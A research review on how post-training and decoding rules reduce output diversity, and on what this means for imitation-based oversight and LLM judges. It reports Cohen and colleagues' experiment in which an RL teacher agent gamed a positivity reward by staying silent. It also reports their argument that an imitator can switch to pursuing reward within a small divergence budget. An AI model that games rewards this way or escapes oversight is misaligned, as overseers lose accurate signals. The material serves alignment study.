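The forward divergence mainly penalises a model for omitting answers the expert gives, and the reverse divergence mainly penalises it for adding answers the expert doesn't give, as in the toy problem of Ke and colleagues. If the expert warns 25% of the time and a model never does, the reverse divergence is only log₂(1/0.75), or 0.42 bits. If the model instead gives 5% of its probability to a kind of review that the expert never writes, the forward divergence can be as low as 0.07 bits. A model therefore incurs only a small penalty for some stray answers in text prediction, and for dropping a minority answer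 under the reverse divergence.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, warn against relying too much on this contrast. The direction matters most when a model is too simple to match its target, such as the single bell curve that steered the racing car into the obstacle. A language model can represent very varied distributions, so ideal training in either direction would bring it close to its target. Whether variety survives then depends mainly on the target.

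### The target of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators choose between pairs of answers. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if the only goal is to maximize reward, the best strategy is to give all the probability to the top-scoring text, even if the reward perfectly measures what people want.

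Developers therefore subtract a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence from the new model to the base model, the one they started from. The distribution that maximises the result is the one behind Tan and colleagues' trade-off between probability and reward:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

Here π₀ is the base model and r is the reward.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for the optimal policy, π*, as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Maximising the KL-penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the model to π*, so training is a form of approximate Bayesian inference. In their view, this explains why the penalty keeps a model fluent and varied. This interpretation also distinguishes a badly chosen target from a failure to reach a good one.

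Even if post-training reaches its target π* exactly, π* can be the wrong target for imitating an expert. The base model estimates what the expert would write, while π* estimates what the expert would write given that annotators approve of it. Take the second version of the code-review example, with 25% warnings, 65% long approvals and 10% "Looks fine." Suppose long approvals get 0.2 more reward than the other reviews because annotators like their thoroughness. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies their weight by e², or about 7.4. Long approvals rise to 93% and warnings fall to 5%, even though the expert's opinion of the code hasn't changed.

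*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty rules out mode collapse, and proves that if the base model gives every answer some probability, the target does too. The proof is correct, but some of those probabilities can be too small to matter. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising expected reward, which the penalty only opposes.

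### Small majorities among annotators

The target can turn a slight preference among annotators into near-certainty. Reward models usually assume that the share p of annotators who prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference in reward:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The difference in reward is then ln(p / (1 − p)). Putting this into the target gives

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

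Suppose the base model gives both answers the same probability and 60% of annotators prefer A. With β = 0.1, A becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7, times as likely as the other answer, so it gets 98.3% of the probability. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the same rule and give an example in which an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1.

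| Annotators who prefer A | A's share at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

The annotators can also overrule the expert. If the expert gives answer A only 10% of the time but 60% of annotators prefer it, the trained model gives A 86.5% of the time at β = 0.1.

Amplifying a majority isn't always harmful. Slocum and colleagues note that annotators disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in their training data, and that much of the disagreement was probably random error. Following the majority removes such errors, as it did for the chess models, but the formula cannot distinguish them from reasonable minority opinions.

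A higher temperature can reverse the effect when the answer is a single token. In the 60/40 case, sampling at a temperature of 10 brings the probability of answer A from 98.3% back to 60%. But the user would have to know β and know that the base model had no preference. Otherwise, the user can't tell from the samples whether the expert gives answer A 60% or 98.3% of the time. In longer texts, a higher temperature also makes nonsense more likely at every token. When Slocum and colleagues sampled two-sentence stories at a temperature of 1.4, one example broke down into code fragments and non-words.

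One proposed remedy splits the KL penalty into two parts with separate weights, one for variety and one for closeness to the base model. With the weight on variety at 1, the model follows the annotators' proportions, adjusted by the base model's preferences. In practice, a lower weight gave the best results, because too much variety reduced quality. The method also restores the annotators' disagreements, which may not match the expert's distribution.

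### Small differences in reward, or none

GX-Chen and colleagues examined how the target divides probability among several good answers. If two answers are equally probable under the base model but their rewards differ by 0.1, the target makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ times as probable when β is 0.001, a value they describe as common.

When two answers differ in base probability as well as reward, β determines which is more probable in the target. In one of their examples, a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a base probability of about 1.7%, while a rarer one has a reward of 1 and a base probability of about 0.26%. The two are equally probable in the target only if β is about 0.132. The common answer is slightly more probable when β is 0.15, but the rarer one is about ten billion times as probable as the common one when β is 0.01.

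If two answers have the same reward, the target distribution keeps their ratio from the base model, whatever β is. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure, because training never makes rare good answers as likely as common ones. The same property is useful when the model is meant to imitate an expert, because it preserves the expert's proportions among acceptable answers.

In practice, training may not preserve the base model's relative probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a 1 or a 2 in a fixed format, with a reward of 1 for either number. They varied β and the random start. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The formula cannot explain the runs that settled on 2, so training must have narrowed the distribution more than its target required.

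Replacing the penalty with a forward KL divergence changes the target, but under common settings the new target is also concentrated on a single high-reward region, according to the 2026 version of the paper. The paper proposes raising the reward of good answers that are rare in the base model until all answers above a quality threshold are equally probable. This suits a search for new molecules, one of the paper's tests, but it would give an opinion the expert expresses in one review out of a hundred as much weight as one the expert expresses in most of them.

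### Annotators' preference for familiar text

Annotators may favour an answer because its wording is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers from a data set called HelpSteer. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. Annotators tended to rate the answer that a base model found more probable as more helpful. Zhang and colleagues modelled the reward as

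r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α × log π₀(y | x)

where α measures the preference for typical text. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. Among answers of equal true quality, the target of reinforcement learning then becomes

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β)

Power sampling is meant to sample from this same distribution, but here training builds it into the model. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. In the first version of the code-review example, the probability of "Looks fine." would rise from 10% to 99.9%, although the expert warns in 60% of reviews.

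That calculation probably exaggerates the effect. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from log-probabilities per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. If annotators respond to the average log-probability per token, the exponent for a 100-token answer is 1 + 0.57/(0.1 × 100), or about 1.06. The data show that the preference exists, but its effect on long answers is less certain.

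Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, verbalized sampling, that needs no training. The user asks for several answers at once, such as five jokes about coffee, each with its probability. They argue that a request for one joke gets the most typical joke, whereas even the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied list. In creative writing, the method raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the average over ten trials closely matched the states' frequencies in a large training corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

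These stated probabilities are also text generated by the post-trained model. A match with how often a corpus mentions Texas is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a model can state how often a particular reviewer would object to a particular change.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared stories written by base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, measuring how much the settings, characters, genres and other features varied. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. Asking for several different stories in one reply reduced the gap but didn't close it. The request didn't ask for probabilities, so this isn't a direct test of verbalized sampling.

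Springer and colleagues also found that models lost more variety the better they fitted the instruction data and the more of it they saw. They attribute this to the data's narrow range of content. To reduce the loss, they labelled documents with their topic and other features during pretraining, then kept instruction tuning from changing how the model chooses those labels. For stories, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in variety with the base model.

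### Where the variety goes

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict the text of example answers, so it minimises forward KL divergence. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found large losses of diversity at this stage. Forward KL should have preserved most of the variety, which suggests that the direction of the divergence isn't the only factor.

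The study covered 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Each version answered every prompt 16 times, on 15 tasks that ranged from mathematics to fiction and contested questions. The table shows how much each stage changed the average difference in meaning between answers to the same prompt, as a percentage of the base model's level.

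| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from the written reasoning of just two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and then learned from a broader mix of sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. A model that perfectly learns a narrow set of answers becomes narrow, even when trained with forward KL divergence. Reinforcement learning on the Think version used no KL penalty and slightly increased variety, so reward training doesn't always narrow a model further.

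In the fiction task, the Think version's stories differed from one another 63% less in meaning than the base model's did, even though their phrasing was more varied. A reader who judges variety by wording could therefore miss the loss of variety in meaning.

Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning. Accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on six tasks with checkable answers, but variety hardly changed. They concluded that the loss of variety is in the models' weights and isn't caused by the reasoning format.

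Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Among correct answers alone, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 57% to 64% in mathematics and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. RL-Zero kept most of its variety but solved only 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

The narrowing also limits how much repeated sampling can correct. A majority vote among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy in school mathematics by 24 percentage points, but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's answers were nearly all correct and alike. Voting lowered every model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

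### Defaults that instructions cannot override

A narrow default would matter less if users could get the missing view by asking for it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether asking still works after one-sided training. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, each expressing one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards each side of six such values, which made twelve training runs per model.

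Under supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions well before they had seen all the training data once, even in areas of life, such as work and family, that the researchers had left out of it. With more training, the models stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the other side. Reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization, which trains on annotators' choices without a separate reward model, had similar effects. A weaker KL penalty made these effects worse.

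When an instruction failed, the model usually could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view. Dierking and colleagues then trained the final Llama models only to identify the views. After a small number of updates, both identification and instruction-following rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the default changed little.

The ability was therefore easy to restore, though some of the recovery may be due to the similar wording of the two kinds of prompt. The training was deliberately one-sided, so the experiment doesn't measure how much ordinary post-trained models have lost. Even when a model can argue either side on request, its arguments don't show how often the expert would take each side.

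### Evidence that less is lost, or that training can restore it

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, dispute that the loss of variety is mostly a loss of information. They found that aligned models leave out irrelevant and unhelpful material and write longer answers, each covering information that a base model spreads over several answers. They found little evidence that alignment suppresses useful information. Base models could produce answers much like those of aligned models when the prompt included examples and hints about content.

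If this holds for code review, a single post-trained review might approve the change and also mention the possible flaw. That would be more useful than a random sample with a 75% chance of omitting the flaw. But a reader couldn't tell from the review whether the expert raises the flaw 25% or 60% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their measurements of correct answers that each side is partly right, to a degree that depends on the task.

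Post-trained models can also be too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares four instruction-tuned models of about two to four billion parameters with real people. It divides the probability that two independent model answers to the same question match by the same probability for people. A ratio of 2 means the model's answers match twice as often as people's, and a ratio below 1 means the model is too varied.

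On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to the human level. For computer programs, where the researchers measured structural similarity instead of exact matches, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models were too varied, and both Gemma models were too uniform.

Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the human answers. After about 3,000 examples, all twelve combinations of model and survey had median ratios within 10% of the human level. For programs, all four models moved closer to the human level, some from above and some from below. But fine-tuning on a small amount of data could move a model further away. The model that began closest to the human level on the surveys reached a ratio of 2.22 on one of them before it recovered.

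They also proved a limit on the error. If C(p) is the probability that two human answers match and C(q) is the same probability for the model, then

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

with the KL divergence in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A forward divergence of 0.01 nats therefore limits the error to 0.1. This supports a final round of training on the expert's own answers, as text prediction reduces exactly this divergence.

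A model's verdicts can vary as much as the expert's without following the same distribution. If the expert warns 25% of the time and the model warns 75% of the time, two independent verdicts from the expert match with probability 62.5%, and so do two from the model.

### The silent teacher

Reinforcement learning can also turn a rare degenerate output into a common one, as Cohen and colleagues showed in an experiment with simulated conversations between a teacher and a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. Mixtral also served as the base model, and a KL penalty discouraged the agent from diverging from it.

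After each reply from the student, a separate model rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. A conversation ended after 256 tokens, so shorter turns left room for more rewards.

Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a setting that worked. A low penalty no longer restrained the agent once it found a high-reward strategy, and a high penalty kept it from starting to learn. They therefore set a strict limit on the KL divergence over a whole conversation, 20 nats in three runs and 10 nats in four. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent learned too little.

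When allowed 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing. After several empty turns, the student's replies were empty too, and each earned a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. The first few silences used much of the 20 nats, but later ones added little divergence because Mixtral predicted that the pattern would continue. With 10 nats, the agent couldn't change the spacing or keep every reply empty, but it used nearly all of its allowance to move towards silence.

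GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it preferred the first teacher in each pair.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Making the conversations longer, with the same total divergence budget, didn't bring the agent closer to normal behaviour. Empty replies were about as frequent as in the shorter conversations with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the divergence per token was smaller. An agent can therefore diverge early in a way that changes its behaviour for the rest of the conversation and still have a low average divergence per token.

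An empty answer was also the most probable output of many translation models, but they rarely produced it when sampled. Here, training made empty answers common, so sampling from the trained agent does not prevent them.

### Close to the imitator, far from the human

The agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but probably diverged further than that from real teachers. If an agent always does something that the base model does with probability ε, the divergence is ln(1/ε). A limit of 10 nats therefore allows behaviour with a probability of one in 22,026, and a limit of 20 nats allows behaviour with a probability of one in 485 million. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who is trying to talk.

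Text prediction makes the KL divergence from the person to the imitator small, and the KL penalty limits the divergence from the agent to the imitator. But safety depends on the divergence from the agent to the person, which can be infinite even when the other two are small. Suppose again that an imitator gives a one-in-a-million probability to an action that the person never takes. The divergence from the person to the imitator is about a millionth of a nat, and an agent that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence of zero from it. Yet the divergence from the agent to the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes takes that action.

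Cohen and colleagues also prove that more data hardly helps an ideal Bayesian imitator. This imitator considers every computable model of the person and gives a model that takes L bits to write down a prior weight of 2⁻ᴸ. For each model of the person, there is a rival that behaves identically until some new event occurs and then pursues the reward. Because the event has never happened, no past data can favour the original over the rival. The rival's weight is lower only because of the extra bits that describe the switch:

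Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v) + d

Here K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, U is the goal, E is the new event, v is a number that sets how much reward to reach, and d is a small constant. The imitator must give the rivals at least a share of about 2^(−Δ), so an agent can switch to pursuing the reward with a KL divergence of at most about Δ bits. The amount of data about the person doesn't appear in this formula. More data only means that more of the simple events have already happened, and the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows extremely slowly.

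No real model is such an imitator, and Mixtral wasn't explicitly Bayesian. The theorem also assumes that strategies for getting nearly the maximum reward are simple to describe. The experiment didn't test this assumption, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. It did show that a small KL budget can allow a lasting switch to simple behaviour that the human would hardly ever show.

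Limiting total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability, doesn't help either. Cohen and colleagues show that a model trained under this limit would raise the probabilities of only the reward-maximising actions, even with a perfect imitation of the person. They would instead limit the KL divergence from the conservative imitator that asks for help when its models disagree, but they had no practical way to build one from a language model.

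## What an imitated overseer reports under each decoding rule

Even if a model retains the expert's distribution, a reader sees only the output that the decoding rule selects. The information lost depends on whether the overseer gives a verdict, such as "flaw" or a score from 1 to 9, or writes a full review. A one-token verdict can't end too early, and its probability isn't split among paraphrases. But reporting only the most probable verdict hides doubt, because a model that gives "no flaw" a probability of 55% returns the same answer as one that gives it 99%. A written review chosen the same way can also hide doubt, and it can be short and generic.

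### Oversight that predicts human judgement

Hubinger and colleagues want predictive models to predict humans rather than AI systems, because a prediction of what a dangerous AI would write could be dangerous. In one test at temperature zero, GPT-3.5 generated an article headed "The future of AI". They then asked who had written it, and the model output "an AI writer". They took this to suggest that the model assigned most of its probability to an AI author.

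A greedy answer can't show how the model divides probability among possible authors. Suppose the model gives "an AI writer" a probability of 30% and divides the other 70% among hundreds of human names. Greedy decoding names the AI writer, although a human author is more than twice as probable.

Model judges are a more common form of oversight by prediction. Developers prompt or train a language model to rate other models' answers, then check how well its ratings match human ratings.

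Hubinger and colleagues come close to describing mode-seeking as a hazard when they mention the repetitive text that davinci produced at temperature zero. But they present it as an obstacle to getting sensible text, not as a way for an accurate prediction to mislead an overseer. The argument that mode-seeking can mislead an overseer combines two separate literatures: decoding research, which mostly concerns translation, stories and dialogue, and alignment research on which people or systems are safe to imitate. Other alignment researchers may already have made this connection.

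### How developers decode model judges

Several recent evaluations run their judges at or near temperature zero. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature zero to grade the answers of 16 models. Kimi K2.6, another model it tested, rejects requests at temperature zero, so that setting isn't always available. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) also used temperature zero for most of its tests, to make the results as repeatable as possible.

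Other evaluations sample from the judge model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) ran single judges at a temperature of 0.1, but used 0.7 when it formed a jury by asking one judge several times. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used the default temperature of 1.0 to reflect real-world use, and asked two small GPT-4 models to make each comparison 50 times. These examples show that both practices continue, but not how common each setting is.

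### One verdict under several rules

Suppose the overseer in the code-review example must answer "flaw" or "no flaw". The table compares an expert who warns in 60% of reviews with one who warns in 25%.

| Rule | Expert warns 60% of the time | Expert warns 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable verdict | "Flaw" | "No flaw" |
| Typical sampling, τ = 50% | "Flaw" | "No flaw" |
| Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 | "Flaw" 69% of the time | "Flaw" 10% of the time |
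| Ancestral sampling | "Flaw" 60% of the time | "Flaw" 25% of the time |
| MBR, if a missed flaw costs five times as much as a false alarm | "Flaw" | "Flaw" |
| Report the probability of "flaw" | 60% | 25% |

A single report from any of the first five rules is one word, so it doesn't show how sure the expert would be. A developer who can see the model's token probabilities can read the figures in the last row directly. Otherwise, the developer has to estimate them from repeated samples. For a verdict with a probability of 55%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with ten samples and 5 points with a hundred, so it takes hundreds of samples to distinguish a narrow majority from an even split.

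### The mean score against the greedy score

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether these probabilities make a judge more accurate. They compared the most probable score, which greedy decoding returns, with the mean score:

mean = Σ k × P(k)

where P(k) is the probability that the judge gives to score k.

For example, suppose a judge gives one answer a 6 with probability 15%, a 7 with 45% and an 8 with 40%. It gives another answer a 6 with 40%, a 7 with 50% and an 8 with 10%. The most probable score is 7 for both, so greedy decoding ties them. The mean scores are 7.25 and 6.70, so the first answer ranks higher by mean.

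The judges were GPT-4o, two general models with seven or eight billion parameters, and Prometheus-2-7B, a model built for evaluation. They had to identify which of two responses people preferred. RewardBench has 2,985 such pairs in four categories, and MT-Bench has 1,132 pairs on which the human raters were unanimous. A correct choice earned one point and a tie half a point.

Wang and colleagues asked for judgments in three ways: a score for each response on its own, scores for both together, or a direct choice between them. They tried each with and without a short explanation first. Across four judges and five sets of questions, the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. The table shows overall accuracy on RewardBench when the judges scored each response on its own.

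| Judge | No explanation, greedy / mean | Explanation first, greedy / mean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 / 88.0 | 85.1 / 87.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 / 79.3 | 69.6 / 72.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7 / 72.1 | 60.4 / 63.8 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0 / 75.2 | 64.3 / 64.6 |

On MT-Bench, the mean gained between 2.7 and 9.6 points without an explanation. With an explanation, it gained up to 3.8 points for three judges and lost 0.4 for Prometheus. Without an explanation, the gains were especially large in RewardBench's reasoning category, at 7.7 points for GPT-4o and 17.1 for Llama.

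The total of 92 makes the comparison between the two rules look cleaner than it was. When a judge saw both responses together, Wang and colleagues asked twice, reversing the order of the responses the second time. For the mean, they averaged the two distributions and then chose, but for greedy decoding they made a choice from each distribution and then combined the choices. This difference didn't arise when the judge scored each response separately, and the mean still won about four-fifths of those comparisons.

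### Ties, and cases where the mode did as well

Most of the mean's advantage came from ties. Without an explanation, GPT-4o's greedy scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the mean scored 72% on those pairs. Greedy decoding scored 50% on them because a tie earns half a point, so they account for 0.17 × (72 − 50), or about 3.7 points, of the mean's 4.0-point gain. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. When the greedy scores did not tie, the two rules were about equally accurate.

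A finer scale did not reliably solve the problem. When GPT-4o scored from 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 9, greedy ties rose from 17% to 20% and accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. With the mean rounded to a whole number, the same change reduced ties from 16% to 3% and raised accuracy from 85.2% to 86.5%. A finer scale may spread the probability over more scores, making the most probable score less representative of the whole distribution.

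Rules that gave extra weight to low scores also did well. Reducing each mean based on the spread of the scores below it raised accuracy on RewardBench by 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama. Another rule gave a response a low score if the judge assigned even a 1% probability to a low score. This rule beat greedy decoding for both judges on both benchmarks, though it was less accurate than the mean. A small chance of a serious fault, which greedy decoding ignores, can therefore be useful evidence.

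When the judge chose directly between two responses, the mode did about as well as the mean, provided the distributions from the two presentation orders were averaged first. Suppose a judge prefers response A with 90% probability in one order and 45% when the responses are swapped. Taking the most probable verdict each time gives one vote for each response. Averaging first gives A 67.5%, so both the mode and the mean favor A. With Llama on RewardBench, averaging first raised the mode's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%, almost the same as the mean's 73.2%.

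The mode and the mean were also less than one point apart in accuracy when GPT-4o ranked a whole list of responses, across three benchmarks and three ways of reading the ranking. But the mean had a lower squared error every time, because it also indicated how strong each preference was.

### Why squared error favors the mean

Suppose a score S is uncertain and the overseer reports a number a. The expected squared error is

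E[(S − a)²] = Var(S) + (E[S] − a)²

The variance, Var(S), doesn't depend on the report. The second term is zero when a is the mean and positive otherwise, so the mean is the best report. Minimum Bayes risk decoding with squared-error loss also returns the mean.

For a verdict, let 1 stand for "flaw" and 0 for "no flaw", so the mean is the probability of a flaw. If that probability is 45%, greedy decoding reports 0, which has an expected squared error of 0.45. Reporting the mean, 0.45, reduces the error to about 0.25. If the probability is 1%, the expected squared error is 0.0100 for reporting 0 and 0.0099 for reporting the mean. Greedy decoding therefore adds almost no error when the expert is nearly certain, and adds the most when the expert is nearly undecided.

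The accuracy test on MT-Bench left out 682 pairs on which human raters disagreed, where reporting doubt would matter most. Wang and colleagues included these pairs when they measured squared error against the raters' average verdict. When the models scored each response separately and without an explanation, using the mean instead of the mode lowered this error from 0.145 to 0.097 for GPT-4o and from 0.142 to 0.104 for Llama.

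A mean can hide disagreement too. If half of all experts would give a program a 1 and the other half would give it a 9, the mean is 5, the same as if every expert gave it a 5. The reader needs the whole distribution, or at least its spread, to tell these cases apart.

### Reasoning before a verdict

A judge that writes an explanation before scoring can look more certain than it is. GPT-4o's scores for RewardBench responses had an average standard deviation of about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without an explanation, but only about 0.3 when the explanation came first. When the mean score was used, removing the explanation improved accuracy in 30 of the 40 comparisons in which the judge gave scores.

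The narrowing happens because the judge writes one line of reasoning and then gives a verdict that fits it. The full probability of a verdict v is a sum over every line of reasoning r that the judge might write:

P(v | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(v | x, r)

Suppose 60% of the code reviewer's lines of reasoning make "flaw" 95% probable, and the rest make it 5% probable. The overall probability of "flaw" is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 5% = 59%. But after any single line of reasoning, the judge's probability is either 95% or 5%. Averaging over many sampled lines would recover the 59%, but Wang and colleagues tested only a single greedy explanation.

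Reasoning can still improve accuracy enough to be worth the lost uncertainty. When Prometheus chose directly between two responses on MT-Bench, using the mean, it was 75.4% accurate with an explanation and 33.4% accurate without one. These explanations were short and came from 2023 and 2024 models, so current reasoning models may gain more from reasoning or lose less of their uncertainty.

### Written reviews

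Written reviews, such as a warning and an approval, can't be averaged the way scores of 3 and 7 can, so reporting a probability doesn't show the reader what the expert would object to.

Asking for the verdict first and the explanation second solves only part of the problem. As Wang and colleagues point out, the explanation then reflects only the chosen verdict. If the model chooses "no flaw" at 55%, it then explains why the program is sound, and the reader never learns what the other 45% of reviews would have warned about. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, writing one explanation for each possible verdict. In the code-review example, the overseer could report a 25% chance of a warning and include a review that names the flaw.

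The mode of a written review can also be generic. When Hubinger and colleagues asked a model for an ARC technical report with a full solution to alignment, the output at temperature zero described a report containing a comprehensive approach and a set of principles, but did not supply the solution. This was a single output from a model trained on human feedback, so the vagueness may have come from that training, from a lack of ability or from the decoding rule.

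Hubinger and colleagues recommend prompts that specify the format and voice, so that the model uses less of its capacity to predict synonyms and layout. Such a prompt also leaves fewer ways to word the same point, which can make a specific review more probable. In the first version of the code-review example, a form that left only five equally probable wordings of the warning would make one of them the most probable review.

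### Simulated respondents and reviewers

When a model stands in for a group of people, its repeated answers to a question should differ about as often as the people's answers do. Skobelev and colleagues tested models on opinion surveys, and most gave answers that varied too little until they were trained further on human answers.

Changing the temperature is unlikely to work as well. Suppose a model splits 90% to 10% on a question where people split 70% to 30%. A temperature of about 2.6 corrects this. But if the model correctly predicts a 90% to 10% split on another question, the same temperature would change that prediction to 70% to 30%. If the model favors the option that most people reject, no temperature can reverse the order. Sampling settings can therefore restore the right average variety and still give the wrong proportions on individual questions.

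There is less evidence about simulated peer reviewers. Daheim and Gurevych rated how useful their model-written reviews were, but did not test whether the reviews disagreed as often as human ones. A set of varied reviews could still omit the objections that human reviewers would raise.

### Whether the hazard is small in practice

One could reply that deployed systems mostly sample, reason before they answer and are trained to be useful, so they rarely return a blank or a generic phrase. Several tests of judges support the view that decoding has little effect on verdicts.

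*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3.2 marked answers to 1,151 physics questions at three temperatures. Without a model solution, its average error was 18.5% to 19.7% of the marks across the three temperatures. The error was about 11% with a correct solution and 36% to 37% with a false one, so the information in the prompt affected the error far more than the temperature did.

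*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that agreement between LLM judges and people hardly changed between temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the inconsistency of two Qwen judges also stayed about the same from 0.1 to 0.9. On hard questions, the smaller judge's score for inconsistency about a single pair of answers stayed at 0.38.

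These results concern averages over many items, which can stay the same while greedy decoding hides doubt about particular items. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) shows both effects. Its judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of each response's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The mean scores still ranked the responses about equally well at every temperature, correlating at about 0.88 with the known levels. The three levels were far apart, which made the responses easy to rank, and temperature might matter more for close decisions.

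The reply is therefore stronger for blank and generic answers than for hidden doubt. Sampling helps only if the system draws enough samples or reports the probabilities, and many judges don't sample. Reasoning can make a divided judge look certain. Training for usefulness makes empty answers less common, as exact search showed for Alpaca and Guanaco, but can also change how often the model predicts an objection.

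### Whether a pure imitator would be capable enough

Another objection is that pure imitators may never be capable enough for this kind of oversight. Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that a model trained to copy people can reproduce what they know now, but not the way they learn over months and years. Human learning changes the brain, while a trained imitator's weights stay fixed.

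Byrnes illustrates this with a program that learns an Atari game by trial and error over a million attempts. Suppose a network like a language model is trained on the whole process, and its developers then freeze its weights and have it repeatedly output the most likely next move. To keep improving as the program would, the network would have to reproduce millions of weight changes in its temporary internal activity. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do this, but Byrnes thinks no practical network of this kind could.

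Commenters replied that a model can write notes to itself and build on them, so its learning doesn't have to fit into a single pass through the network. Byrnes answered that the model reads its notes with the same fixed weights, so a model that had never seen linear algebra would understand its own notes on the subject no better than a textbook. One critic argued that good notes could explain a new idea in terms the model already understands, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write such notes. Another attributed the limit to the network's fixed number of layers, not to imitation, and suggested that a network with a lasting internal memory might avoid it.

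The dispute is unresolved, and the abilities of current frontier models don't settle it, because their training includes reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Adding another way to learn could also remove the limit, but the model would no longer be a pure imitator, so Cohen and Hutter's argument for the safety of imitation would need further support to apply.

Sampling would not remove the limit either, since the limit comes from what the model can learn to predict. But always choosing the most likely move could make the problem worse, because people and programs learn partly from unusual attempts, and a mode-seeking imitator would leave out many of them.

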